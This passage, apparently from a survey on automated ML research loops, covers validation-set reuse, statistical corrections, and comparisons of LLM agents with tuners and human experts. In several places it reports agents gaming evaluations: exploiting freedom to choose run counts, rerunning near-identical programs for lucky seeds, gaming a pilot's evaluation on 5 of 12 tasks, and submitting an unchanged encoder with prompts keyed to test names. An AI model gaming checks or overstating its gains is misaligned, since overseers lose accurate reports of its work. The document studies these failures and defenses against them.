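Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, prove a version of this result for loops in which every proposal is equally harmful and each round uses fresh test questions. They also tested for the decline in language models that rewrite their own instructions. An early experiment seemed to show it on one task, but the effect did not replicate. In the repeat, the loops ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy (standard error 0.7), while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. The false reports of progress are therefore better established than the decline.

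### How far to shrink an observed gain

Someone who wants to know what an accepted change is really worth should move the observed gain toward the average effect of all proposals. If true effects follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *τ*, and the measured gain has a standard error of *e*, the best estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+e^2}\,(\text{observed gain}-\mu)$$

An experimenter can estimate *τ* from a batch of proposals by taking the variance of their measured gains and subtracting the part due to noise.

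Suppose the speedrun has a well-measured baseline, its proposals have an average effect of zero, and *τ* is 0.0007, half the run-to-run noise. After one run, the estimated true gain is a fifth of the observed gain, so an apparent 0.003 becomes 0.0006. After eight runs, the estimate is two-thirds of the observed gain, or 0.002. If the average proposal instead worsens the result by 0.0007, an apparent gain of 0.0028 from one run gives an estimated true gain of zero.

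That pessimistic case may be realistic. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction after the first round. With 16 test questions, the winner's true lead over the average candidate in its batch was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. But if large gains are rare and much bigger than the rest, the bell-curve assumption will make the formula shrink them too much.

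### Reusing one validation set

Running more seeds can't remove every bias, because every run is scored on the same validation data. A search that repeatedly selects on those examples will favour changes that happen to suit them. This risk is smaller when the validation set is large. The speedrun computes its loss on about 10.5 million tokens, while many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions.

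Hu and Tang measured this bias in a study they designed in advance. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. They then checked accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions in the fixed set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. When a newer model started from an already good instruction, loops with 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the 600 unused questions fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

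*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of false acceptances: picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and using earlier results on the same data to design later candidates. Ordinary corrections for multiple testing cover the first two. The paper's method, REUSE, also controls the third. It gives the proposing model only the identity of the accepted candidate, if any, and not the scores. It then divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

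In one experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest cover. Under the existing acceptance methods tested, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were false. REUSE accepted no false changes, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative.

This protection makes small gains harder to confirm as the search goes on. Sun and colleagues' formula implies that, with eight candidates per round and a 5% overall error rate, the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 times larger in round 200, after five acceptances, than in round 1. If the old and new programs disagree on 5% of 10,000 test cases, the smallest detectable gain rises from about 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. Keeping it at 0.8 in round 200 would require about seven times as many test cases.

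Stricter acceptance rules can also reject real gains. None of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried improved the final result of a whole search, and on one task a standard significance test lost 7 and 12 points of true gain. Their loops often had one large improvement to find early, so rejecting it meant losing a large gain. False acceptances do more harm in a search that adds many small changes.

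### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to reduce noise is to run each candidate with more seeds. Using eight seeds instead of one cuts the noise in a candidate's average result by almost two-thirds, but a budget of 700 runs then covers only 87 candidates.

Paired seeds can be cheaper. If the old and new programs run on the same seeds, luck that affects both cancels out in the difference. When the correlation between their scores is *ρ*, the number of runs needed falls to

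$$16\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

so a correlation of 0.8 saves four-fifths of the runs. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows how much shared seeds can help. It compared 124-million-parameter models whose settings differed but should have produced the same loss curve. With shared seeds, their training losses differed 4 to 9 times less than those of identical programs with different seeds. In Prime Intellect's experiment, 42 of about 100 agent runs discovered that rerunning a program on the same seed still changes the loss, because GPU arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable, but by much less than changing the seed does. Several agents rebuilt their testing around paired comparisons.

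Pairing works best for configuration changes. A new learning rate leaves the initial weights alone, but a new layer can change all of them, and then the two runs no longer share the same random noise. djdumpling reduced this problem by initializing every new component at zero, so that the new network's first output was identical to the old one's. Without a precaution like this, a search can detect smaller gains from tuning than from architecture on the same budget.

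Staged testing saves runs by concentrating them on the candidates that still look promising. Its standard form, successive halving, gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worst half or more, increases the budget for the rest and repeats. For example, a search could give 100 candidates one run each, the best 20 another three runs, and the best four another eight. That takes 192 runs instead of the 800 needed to run all 100 eight times. However, the first cut loses about 12% of changes with a true gain of 2*s* and 44% of those with a gain of 1*s*. The final estimate should use only the last eight runs, because the search used the earlier ones to pick the winner, which biases them upward.

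djdumpling screened ideas with one run and gave the survivors eight. The stronger agents in Prime Intellect's experiment used one, three and then eight. The number of runs at each stage has to be fixed in advance, since someone who tests after each of ten batches and stops at the first success will pass a useless change about 19% of the time, not 5%. Prime Intellect fixed the final count at eight because earlier agents had exploited the freedom to choose it. Some agents also reran nearly identical programs to benefit from chance.

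An experimenter can also remove false gains after accepting them. In leave-one-out pruning, the experimenter takes out one accepted change at a time and retrains. Prime Intellect did this in its earlier speedrun search, using about 5% of all runs. The most thorough round, which also readjusted some settings, improved the record by about 20 steps by removing harmful components. When each change is too small to test alone, testing them all together takes less compute. Karpathy did this on the 24-layer model. A joint test can confirm the total gain but can't show which changes produced it.

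A final test set that the search has never touched gives an unbiased estimate of the total gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, which took a tenth as much compute as the search. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. For training code, the final test should use new seeds as well as new text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which accounts only for the choice of test questions.

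The agent running the search must not see the final test scores. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) manipulated the test results shown to an automated research system and found that the system chose different candidates, even when the altered results conflicted with the training and validation scores. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) notes that most such systems use the same score to guide the search and to certify the result, and argues for a separate, protected check.

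### Choosing a less noisy score

All these remedies work better with a score on which good and bad models differ by much more than chance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), examined 30 benchmarks with this in mind, using hundreds of language models with between 60 million and 32 billion parameters. They defined two quantities for each benchmark:

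$$\text{signal}=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\text{mean score}}\qquad \text{noise}=\frac{\text{standard deviation over the last checkpoints}}{\text{mean score}}$$

The signal comes from comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. The noise is the variation between checkpoints, copies of one model saved near the end of training, so measuring it needs no extra runs. To test whether this could stand in for the noise between random seeds, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between seeds (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

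The paper then measured how often a small experiment picks the same winner as a large one. It compared small models trained on each of 25 datasets with billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that both sizes rank in the same order. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio accounted for 63% of its variation between benchmarks.

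The most effective change was to replace each benchmark's usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer. In the table, 150-million-parameter models predict the ranking of billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
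| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

Small models fail almost every mathematics problem, so accuracy is a poor way to tell which one is better. But the probability they assign to the right answer can rise long before they get it right. On Minerva MATH, choosing between datasets by accuracy was no better than chance.

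Two other changes needed no extra training. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. A smaller test can also work better than a larger one, since using only the 16 MMLU subtasks with the best ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over the full benchmark.

These results support autoresearch's choice of bits per byte, but the ratios don't apply directly to a search, because the signal came from 25 quite different datasets, while successive programs in a search may differ by a tenth of a percent. Bits per byte also isn't always better. Using small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's score on Jeopardy, a trivia benchmark, gave an error of 3.5% with the usual score and 18.6% with bits per byte.

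### Large gains stand far above the noise

Early speedrun records suggest that a search for better architectures or objectives can find gains much larger than a tenth of a percent. The Muon optimizer cut training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, or 21%, and a switch to FlexAttention, a faster attention routine that allowed much longer contexts, cut it from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, or 30%. In djdumpling's runs, removing 30 steps raised the loss by 0.0038, so run-to-run noise of 0.0014 equals the effect of removing about 11 steps, or 0.8% of training. By that measure, the two gains are roughly 25 and 40 times the noise, and a single run would have been enough to detect either.

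The simple model of search spaces from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. If its gains are savings in training time and the noise is 0.8%, confirming an average gain takes about 260 runs per arm in the narrow space (0.2% gain), about 160 in the wide space with small gains (0.25%), and ten in the wide space with large gains (1%). Noise therefore strengthens the case for widening a search when the wider space contains much larger gains, but weakens it when the wider space only adds more options.

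But large gains become rare as a program improves. djdumpling's record saved a net 0.6 seconds out of 81.8, after accounting for the gate's extra computing time. That is 0.7%, slightly less than the noise of a single run, and detecting it takes about 20 runs per arm by the rule above. The speedrun's history also makes large gains look easier to find than they are, because it includes only successful ideas, as 4o4-ai notes in a summary of METR's analysis.

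A large gain can also look small, or even negative, in its first test. djdumpling's first version of the attention change used a fixed strength, and every seed missed the target. It worked only after each attention head could learn its own strength and the change covered more layers. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the weaker agents abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed, while the stronger ones kept ideas that showed weak signals and tested them again later. A search can therefore miss a large improvement if the agent drops an idea after a noisy first test, before tuning it.

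## Comparing agents with standard search methods, in fixed settings and in free code

When an agent lowers a model's loss overnight, the starting program clearly had room to improve, but standard tuning software might have found the same gain. That software costs almost nothing beyond the training runs, so if it matches the agent in the same GPU time, the agent has only added expense. Critics on Hacker News asked for a comparison with such software when Karpathy released autoresearch. In neural architecture search, a similar comparison showed that some elaborate methods gained little over random sampling.

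A fair comparison gives both searches the same starting program, the same training budget and the same rule for picking the winner. Changing any one of these can change which search wins.

### Three standard methods

Random search ignores all earlier scores. It can't get stuck in one region, but its 200th trial is no better informed than its first.

A common version of Bayesian optimisation is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which splits past trials into a good group, say the best fifth, and the rest. It estimates how common each configuration *x* is in the good group, *l(x)*, and in the rest, *g(x)*. Then it tries a configuration for which the ratio

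$$\frac{l(x)}{g(x)}$$

is large. If learning rates near 0.02 are common among the good trials and rare among the others, TPE tries more of them.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws its trials from a bell-shaped cloud of configurations:

$$x \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

Here *m* is the centre of the cloud, *σ* its size and *C* (the covariance matrix) its shape. After each batch, the method moves the centre toward the best trials, adjusts the size and stretches the cloud along directions that brought improvement. This lets it learn that two settings should change together, for example that deeper networks need lower learning rates.

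All three methods need someone to write down the settings and their ranges first.

### Tuners against agents on the autoresearch task

Ferreira and colleagues ran the comparison in March 2026 on the autoresearch task, with a language model of about 50 million parameters. They extracted 14 settings from `train.py`, including depth, batch sizes, learning rates and the pattern of attention windows. Each of nine methods then ran three searches. Each search had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for about 288 five-minute trials.

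Four of the nine methods were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses a random forest as its statistical model. Two were versions of LLAMBO, which replaces the statistical model with a language model. One agent read the history of trials and chose values for the 14 settings. Another rewrote `train.py` freely, as in Karpathy's loop. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. Most runs used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and some were repeated with stronger models.

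The table gives the average best score in bits per byte, where lower is better. The search started from about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| Centaur with Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen 27B | Any code | 0.9814 |
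| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any code | 0.9826 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

The agent that could change only the settings did worse than random search and hardly improved on its starting point. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that language models struggle to keep track of a search across many trials. They also argued that avoiding out-of-memory crashes mattered more than trying diverse configurations. A larger network often scores better, but if it doesn't fit on the GPU, the trial crashes and produces no score. When the two versions of LLAMBO used a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, 59% and 64% of their trials ran out of memory.

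But avoiding crashes isn't enough to get a good result. The confined agent with the same tiny model ran out of memory in only 16% of trials and still ended at 0.9908, behind both versions of LLAMBO. It tried very similar settings from one trial to the next. With each setting's range scaled from 0 to 1, its trials had an average spread of 0.037, compared with about 0.3 for LLAMBO.

Editing code requires a more capable model than choosing settings. The code-editing agent's failure rate was 19% with the tiny Qwen model, 12% with the 27B model, 5% with Opus 4.6 and 3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, failed in 87% to 94% of its code-editing trials, mostly because of bugs in its programs rather than running out of memory. Flash-Lite did about as well as the tiny Qwen on the fixed list of settings.

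Centaur runs CMA-ES throughout, but on 30% of trials it gives the language model the current centre, size and shape of the search distribution and lets it override the CMA-ES proposal. In one case, CMA-ES proposed long attention windows and a batch size of 61. The language model switched every window to short, raised a learning rate and rounded the batch size to 64. GPUs handle powers of two well, but CMA-ES has no information about this. The trial set a new best score.

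CMA-ES was still the better proposer overall. In that search, it found one new best for every 10 proposals, while the language model found one for every 15, making 88 of the 275 proposals and finding 6 of the 24 new bests. When Ferreira and colleagues let the 27B model control 80% of trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, about where the confined agent had ended. The language model seems to be useful for making occasional informed suggestions in a search that another method keeps on track.

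### Whether free code helped

With Qwen 27B, the agent improved on the starting score by 0.0096, to 0.9814, when it could edit any code, and by 0.0006, to 0.9904, when it could only choose settings. TPE improved the score by 0.0142 by changing only the 14 settings, which the code-editing agent could also change, so a good search method helped more here than the freedom to edit code.

The code-editing agent saw the whole training program, while the confined agent saw a list of ranges and past scores. Some of the difference in their results may come from the information they had rather than from the width of the search space.

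Each method had only three searches, and TPE's best score varies between searches with a standard deviation of about 0.002, so two methods have to differ by about 0.003 to be distinguishable from noise. By that standard, TPE, CMA-ES and the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 tied. Ferreira and colleagues counted Centaur with the tiny Qwen model, which scored 0.9766, as beating every classical method, but its lead over TPE was only 0.0002.

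By May 2026, they had run TPE and the best Centaur eight times each and most other methods five times, and had added two newer models. They also acknowledged that the original three-seed comparison was statistically weak. In the new runs, TPE averaged 0.9755 and CMA-ES 0.9774.

| Model | Agent, 14 settings | Agent, any code | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.9757 | 0.9753 | 0.9738 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.9752 | 0.9790 | 0.9764 |
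| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9764 | 0.9800 | 0.9780 |

With a strong model, the confined agent does about as well as TPE, and free code no longer gives the agent an advantage. The confined and code-editing agents tie with Opus 4.6, and the code-editing agent is worse by almost 0.004 with the other two models. Averaged over the three models, it is worse by 0.0023, about two standard errors. Qwen therefore probably improved in the wider space because it had handled a list of numbers so badly. Its improvement is weak evidence that the wider space offered better changes that an agent could find.

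Centaur with Opus 4.6 still has the best average, but its lead over TPE has a one-sided p-value of 0.055, and it was one of nine method and model combinations tested. If all nine were truly equal to TPE, at least one would show a lead this strong by chance about 40% of the time, assuming independent tests. Centaur with Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than TPE.

The five-minute limit may also favour the tuners. It penalises new components that slow down each step. The 14 listed settings also include model size and batch size, which strongly affect how much training fits into five minutes.

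Recursive's system reached 0.9109 on the same task, so these results don't show that the wide space contains only weak programs. Its hardware and total budget may have differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that there are much better programs outside the 14 settings than the ones these agents found in 24 hours.

### The starting point and the number of trials

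Agents often look strongest in their first few trials, and the starting configuration can account for part of that strength. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that chose settings for conventional classifiers on eight tabular datasets. After one evaluation, accuracy was 88.7% for the agent and 83.7% for random search, but the agent's first configuration was a fixed default, scored before the loop had called the model. The model's 11 proposals then added 0.40 percentage points to the validation score and nothing on held-out data.

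When Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same default, the language model led by 0.20 points after two evaluations, had lost its lead after five, and trailed by 0.37 points after 12. On one dataset the language model stayed close to the default, and random search finished nine points ahead on held-out data. The main experiment used a small model, Claude Haiku, on problems where most methods tie, so it provides little evidence of how well a frontier agent edits training code. Giving both methods the same default still matters when judging such an agent, because Karpathy's starting program was already well tuned, and a method that had to start from random settings would need many trials just to catch up.

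The rule for picking the winner can matter as much. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents and tuners five trials each on 30 published machine-learning projects, with about a tenth of the normal training per trial. Its main score uses only the fifth trial, regardless of earlier results, but it also reports the best of the five. In the table, 0 means no better than the starting configuration and 1 means as good as the project's reported result.

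| Method | Fifth trial | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

Scoring the last trial penalises random search, because in practice anyone using it would keep the best configuration found. When the best trial is scored instead, as is usual, GPT-5.5 and random search are statistically tied, while Sonnet 4.6 keeps a lead, though each commercial model had only one run. Five trials are also too few for TPE to learn much. The standard version in Optuna, a popular tuning package, makes its first ten draws at random.

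So a language model's general knowledge helps most when there are few trials, while a tuner's tracking of past results becomes more useful as trials accumulate. An overnight autoresearch session of 100 trials is long enough for that tracking to matter. When a training run costs a million dollars, nobody will pay for 100 trials, so an agent's good first guesses could decide the result.

### Giving the agent a statistical model

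If agents lose track of long searches, letting them use a tuner as a tool may help. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) built such a system, Sara, in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score for every untried configuration and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An *acquisition function* combines the two numbers into one value, which is high where the predicted score is good or the uncertainty is large. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation always tries the configuration with the highest value.

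In Sara, the language model makes that decision. Before each trial, it can get predictions, check how well the statistical model fits past results, request proposals within a narrower range, or change the acquisition function. It can then accept a proposal, alter it, or try something else. Sara's language model controls every trial and chooses what to look up, whereas Centaur gives its language model a summary of the search on a fixed share of trials.

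Brunzema and colleagues compared Sara with Ax, a standard Bayesian-optimisation package, and with LLAMBO and Centaur. They ran the language-model methods with Opus 4.8, and also ran Sara with GPT-5.5. Each entry is the median distance from the best possible result over ten searches.

| Problem | Evenly spread points | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara, Opus 4.8 | Sara, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
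| Artificial function, 10 settings | 19.3 | 4.3 | 17.4 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Neural-network tuning (Covertype data) | 10.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Neural-network tuning (Dionis data) | 12.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Simulated Suzuki reaction (chemistry) | 64.2 | 1.3 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

On the artificial function, the language model received no description of the problem, and Sara did about as well as Ax. On the two neural-network problems, the description let the language model start in a good region, but Ax nearly caught up by the end. The methods differed more on the reaction problem, where LLAMBO started well and then stalled, Ax found the good region slowly, and Sara started well and kept improving.

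Centaur was the best method on autoresearch, but on the Dionis data it did worse than testing points spread evenly over the search space, so its autoresearch result can't be generalized to all hybrids. Centaur begins with a period of plain CMA-ES, which may waste too much of a short search.

To measure the statistical model's contribution, Brunzema and colleagues removed it and left the same agent with a command line. On well-known test functions, the agent sometimes recognised the function from its scores, despite renamed settings and a shifted optimum, and then used its knowledge of that function. On randomly generated functions with 12 or 16 settings, which the agent could not have memorised, the version with the statistical model was clearly better. Testing agents on a famous benchmark may likewise measure recall.

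Sara only searches over settings with fixed ranges or options. A Gaussian process needs a measure of how similar two configurations are, and there is no agreed measure for code edits. Treating every edit as a separate category would discard any information about similarity. The remedy is therefore available for configuration search, where agents' results were already close to the tuners', but not yet for free code, where keeping track of the search is harder.

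### Human researchers as the rival

A tuner can't write a new learning rule, so for the widest searches the natural comparison for an agent is a person. The standard comparison used to be *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which has seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a GPU program or using small experiments to choose settings for a large run. Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and gave agents the same machines and starting code.

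Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most were no better than the starting code. The models were o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are out of date, but they gave later work a crossing point between agents and experts to measure.

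METR (2026) uses the crossing point as a measure, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Measuring budgets in dollars puts wages, tokens and GPU time on one scale. The measure assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR compares such an agent to an apple-picker who can reach only the lower branches, so it picks quickly and then stops, and sending it back to the same tree doesn't double the harvest.

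To apply it, METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran six agent searches starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains. Across the models, the horizon ranged from zero to about $3,000, slightly more than the estimated cost of a 1% improvement by a human. METR acknowledges that its estimate of human costs is rough. An inefficient setup also raised the agents' costs, although METR thinks fixing it would not change the horizon dramatically.

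Newer models are considerably better. Prime Intellect started its August 2026 agents from a recipe that needed 3,290 training steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 39% and GPT-5.5 8%. These figures are from each model's best run, which lasted from about a day to almost nine days. After one day, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 4.8 16%, so METR's figure of $3,000 is probably already too low for the best agents.

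The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up published code, but unlike the people who set the record, they knew that a better recipe existed. Prime Intellect included no tuner either. A tuner could have adjusted the starting recipe's learning rates and schedules, and nobody knows how much of the gap that alone would have closed.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Opus 5.5 matched or surpassed human-built baselines on tasks that included pre-training a model. It started its main pre-training run within 44 minutes and scheduled the learning rate by elapsed time, so that it would reach zero just before the deadline. It also measured the hardware's speed before choosing the model size. A tuner working through a list of settings has to run trials to discover such things.

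Published results give a broader human baseline. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 12 hours on eight GPUs to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and Opus 4.6 improved it by 10.4% on average. A separate agent scored the final models on test data that the searching agent couldn't see. In a pilot study without that protection, agents had gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks.

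Most of the changes were familiar engineering, and tuning was the most common kind, but some of the largest gains needed more than tuning. On a task of finding volcanic cones in pictures of Mars, Opus replaced the detection network with a different one and raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4. On a power-grid task, Opus cut the error by 64% after adding a new term to the loss, tripling the weight of an existing coefficient and changing the learning-rate schedule. The final score doesn't show how much each change contributed.

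## Telling architecture gains from tuning gains

Long searches usually produce a better program with several changes that could each explain the gain, as Opus's search did on the power-grid task. The new program may differ from the original in a dozen or more places, and finding out whether its new architecture matters takes more training runs.

### How to attribute a gain

1. Check that the final program does what its description says.
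2. Remove each accepted change in turn, retrain, and see how much worse the score gets.
3. Retune the original program with as much effort as the search spent on the new one.
4. Sort the changes that still help by layer.
5. Look for each of them in earlier papers and code.

The first check can overturn a result by itself. In *AUTOEMBED*, El Assadi, Chung and Shah (2026) had four coding agents train text embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. One agent submitted an encoder byte-for-byte identical to the model it had started from, and two-thirds of its gain came from prompts. Six submissions used prompts keyed to the names of the evaluation tasks. The benchmark's audit of training data revealed none of this. El Assadi and colleagues found it only by reading the agents' logs and comparing the files.

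The second step is the leave-one-out pruning that Prime Intellect used to find harmful components. A program with 20 accepted changes needs 21 versions, so eight runs of each come to 168 runs, or 14 hours at five minutes a run. The results may not add up to the total gain, because changes overlap. Suppose two changes each save 2% of training time alone but only 2.5% together. Removing either one loses 0.5%, so the leave-one-out results sum to 1%. Adding each one alone to the original program gives results that sum to 4%. Averaging a change's gain over every order in which the changes could be added gives shares that sum to the total, in this case (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25% each.

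Twenty changes have far too many possible orders to test them all. Removing all the architecture changes at once and retuning what remains takes less compute and still shows how much they contributed together.

Sorting by layer needs one more category when the score is training time. Systems work makes the hardware do the same calculation faster, without changing what the network learns at each step. Training time is a product:

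$$\text{training time} = \text{steps} \times \text{seconds per step}$$

Pure systems work lowers only the seconds per step. A change to the architecture or the learning rule can save steps while making each step slower. djdumpling's attention gate on the speedrun cut the number of steps by 2.1% but the total time by only 0.7%, so each step took about 1.4% longer.

The final step is to determine whether an agent invented a design or reused one, which a benchmark score can't show. In PreTrainBench, from late 2026, agents train models from scratch in 24 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. An agent could do well by inventing a better design or by carefully following a published recipe. Both are useful, but only a new design would show that agents can go beyond what people have worked out.

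### When retuning removes the gain

In an invented example on the autoresearch task, an agent starts from a program that scores 0.9910 bits per byte. Over 100 trials, it adds a gate to each attention layer, raises the learning rate and halves the batch size. The new program scores 0.9800. In its summary, the agent attributes the improvement to the gate.

The experimenter then gives the old architecture 100 tuning trials of its own and tries the gate with the original settings. Each score below is the average of eight fresh runs, and run-to-run noise is 0.001.

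| | Original settings | Retuned over 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 0.9910 | 0.9805 |
| With the gate | 0.9900 | 0.9800 |

The agent compared the top-left score with the bottom-right one and saw a gain of 0.0110. Retuning the old architecture accounts for 0.0105 of it. The gate adds 0.0005 under most of the settings a user would choose. Eight runs per program can reliably detect only differences of about 0.0014 or more, and confirming a gain of 0.0005 would take 64 runs of each program.

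Comparing the same four scores can also keep a search from rejecting a good architecture. If the gated network scored 0.9930 with the old settings and 0.9760 after retuning, it would look harmful at first but turn out to be better by 0.0045. A new component often needs a different learning rate, so a search that tests it once with inherited settings will reject some good designs.

Equal tuning effort means the same number of trials over the same ranges. If scores vary across settings with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 100 trials will on average be about 0.002 better than the best of 10. An architecture given ten times as many trials will therefore seem better even if it isn't. Tuning done before the search counts too, so an old design that someone has tuned by hand for months has an advantage. The same problem affects comparisons of optimizers.

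The tuning experiments on autoresearch provide a real version of this control. Opus 4.6, free to edit the code, only tied with TPE, which changed 14 settings of the original program. The agent's total gain was therefore no larger than retuning alone could produce. The code changes may still have helped if the agent tuned poorly and they made up the difference. Removing them and running TPE on the remaining program would settle the question.

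Researchers can also build the stronger baseline once and share it. *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, by flukeskywalker, rearranges the ingredients of the NanoGPT speedrun for this purpose, because the record program mixes architecture changes with others, such as upgrades to PyTorch, the software library it runs on.

### Li's 10,469 trials

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents perform genuine architecture search. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days building models that detect collisions in dashcam videos. They completed 10,469 trials, using 3,227 GPU-hours of training and about $2,000 in language model calls.

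Each collision detector had two main parts. A backbone, a large pretrained network with fixed weights, turned the video frames into numbers, and a smaller encoder learned to combine those numbers over time. The agents chose from 6 backbones, 5 encoders, 4 ways of pooling the encoder's output, 3 losses and 300 combinations of batch size, schedule, clip length and training length. These choices give 108,000 discrete configurations, each with further continuous settings such as the learning rate.

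Li scored the detectors by average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every collision above every ordinary clip. Half of the clips showed a collision or near miss, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. To separate architecture from settings, Li grouped the trials by backbone and encoder and calculated

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between the groups' averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

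In 838 trials run after the last bug fix, architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. The other 6% was variation within architectures, which Li attributes to settings.

#### What the 94% measures

This percentage depends heavily on how bad the worst options are. Suppose half of the trials use a backbone that averages 0.90, the other half use one that averages 0.56, and scores for each backbone vary across settings with a standard deviation of 0.04. Architecture then explains 95% of the variation. Once the search drops the worse backbone, architecture explains none of the remaining variation, and only the settings are left to improve.

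Li's data look similar. One image backbone, DINOv3-B, scored 0.556, barely better than chance, while the 50 best trials with V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video, averaged 0.896. All of the 100 best trials used V-JEPA 2, and 92 of the 100 worst used a DINOv3 backbone. Among the 2,039 trials with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation, and the rest came from other choices and noise.

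The groups also had very different sizes. When Li sampled ten trials from each of 11 groups, the share explained by architecture fell from 94% to 50%. Even meaningless labels would explain about 9% with that many groups and trials.

The 94% figure is based on 838 of the search's 10,469 trials, or 8%, and only 1,337 trials had complete configuration records. The agents also chose which combinations to try, and they may have given promising architectures better settings. The same problem affects El Assadi and colleagues' experiments, in which full fine-tuning gained 8.9 points on average and a less compute-intensive method gained 2.2. They warn that this comparison is observational because the agents picked their own methods.

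"Architecture" in Li's study mostly means choosing from a menu of components that people had already built, which is a much narrower search than writing a new network. The one exception came after the bug fixes, when the agents proposed joining the outputs of three backbones, which the original menu didn't allow. They generated more than 50 variants, and the best scored 0.9010, below the 0.9245 of the best single-backbone model.

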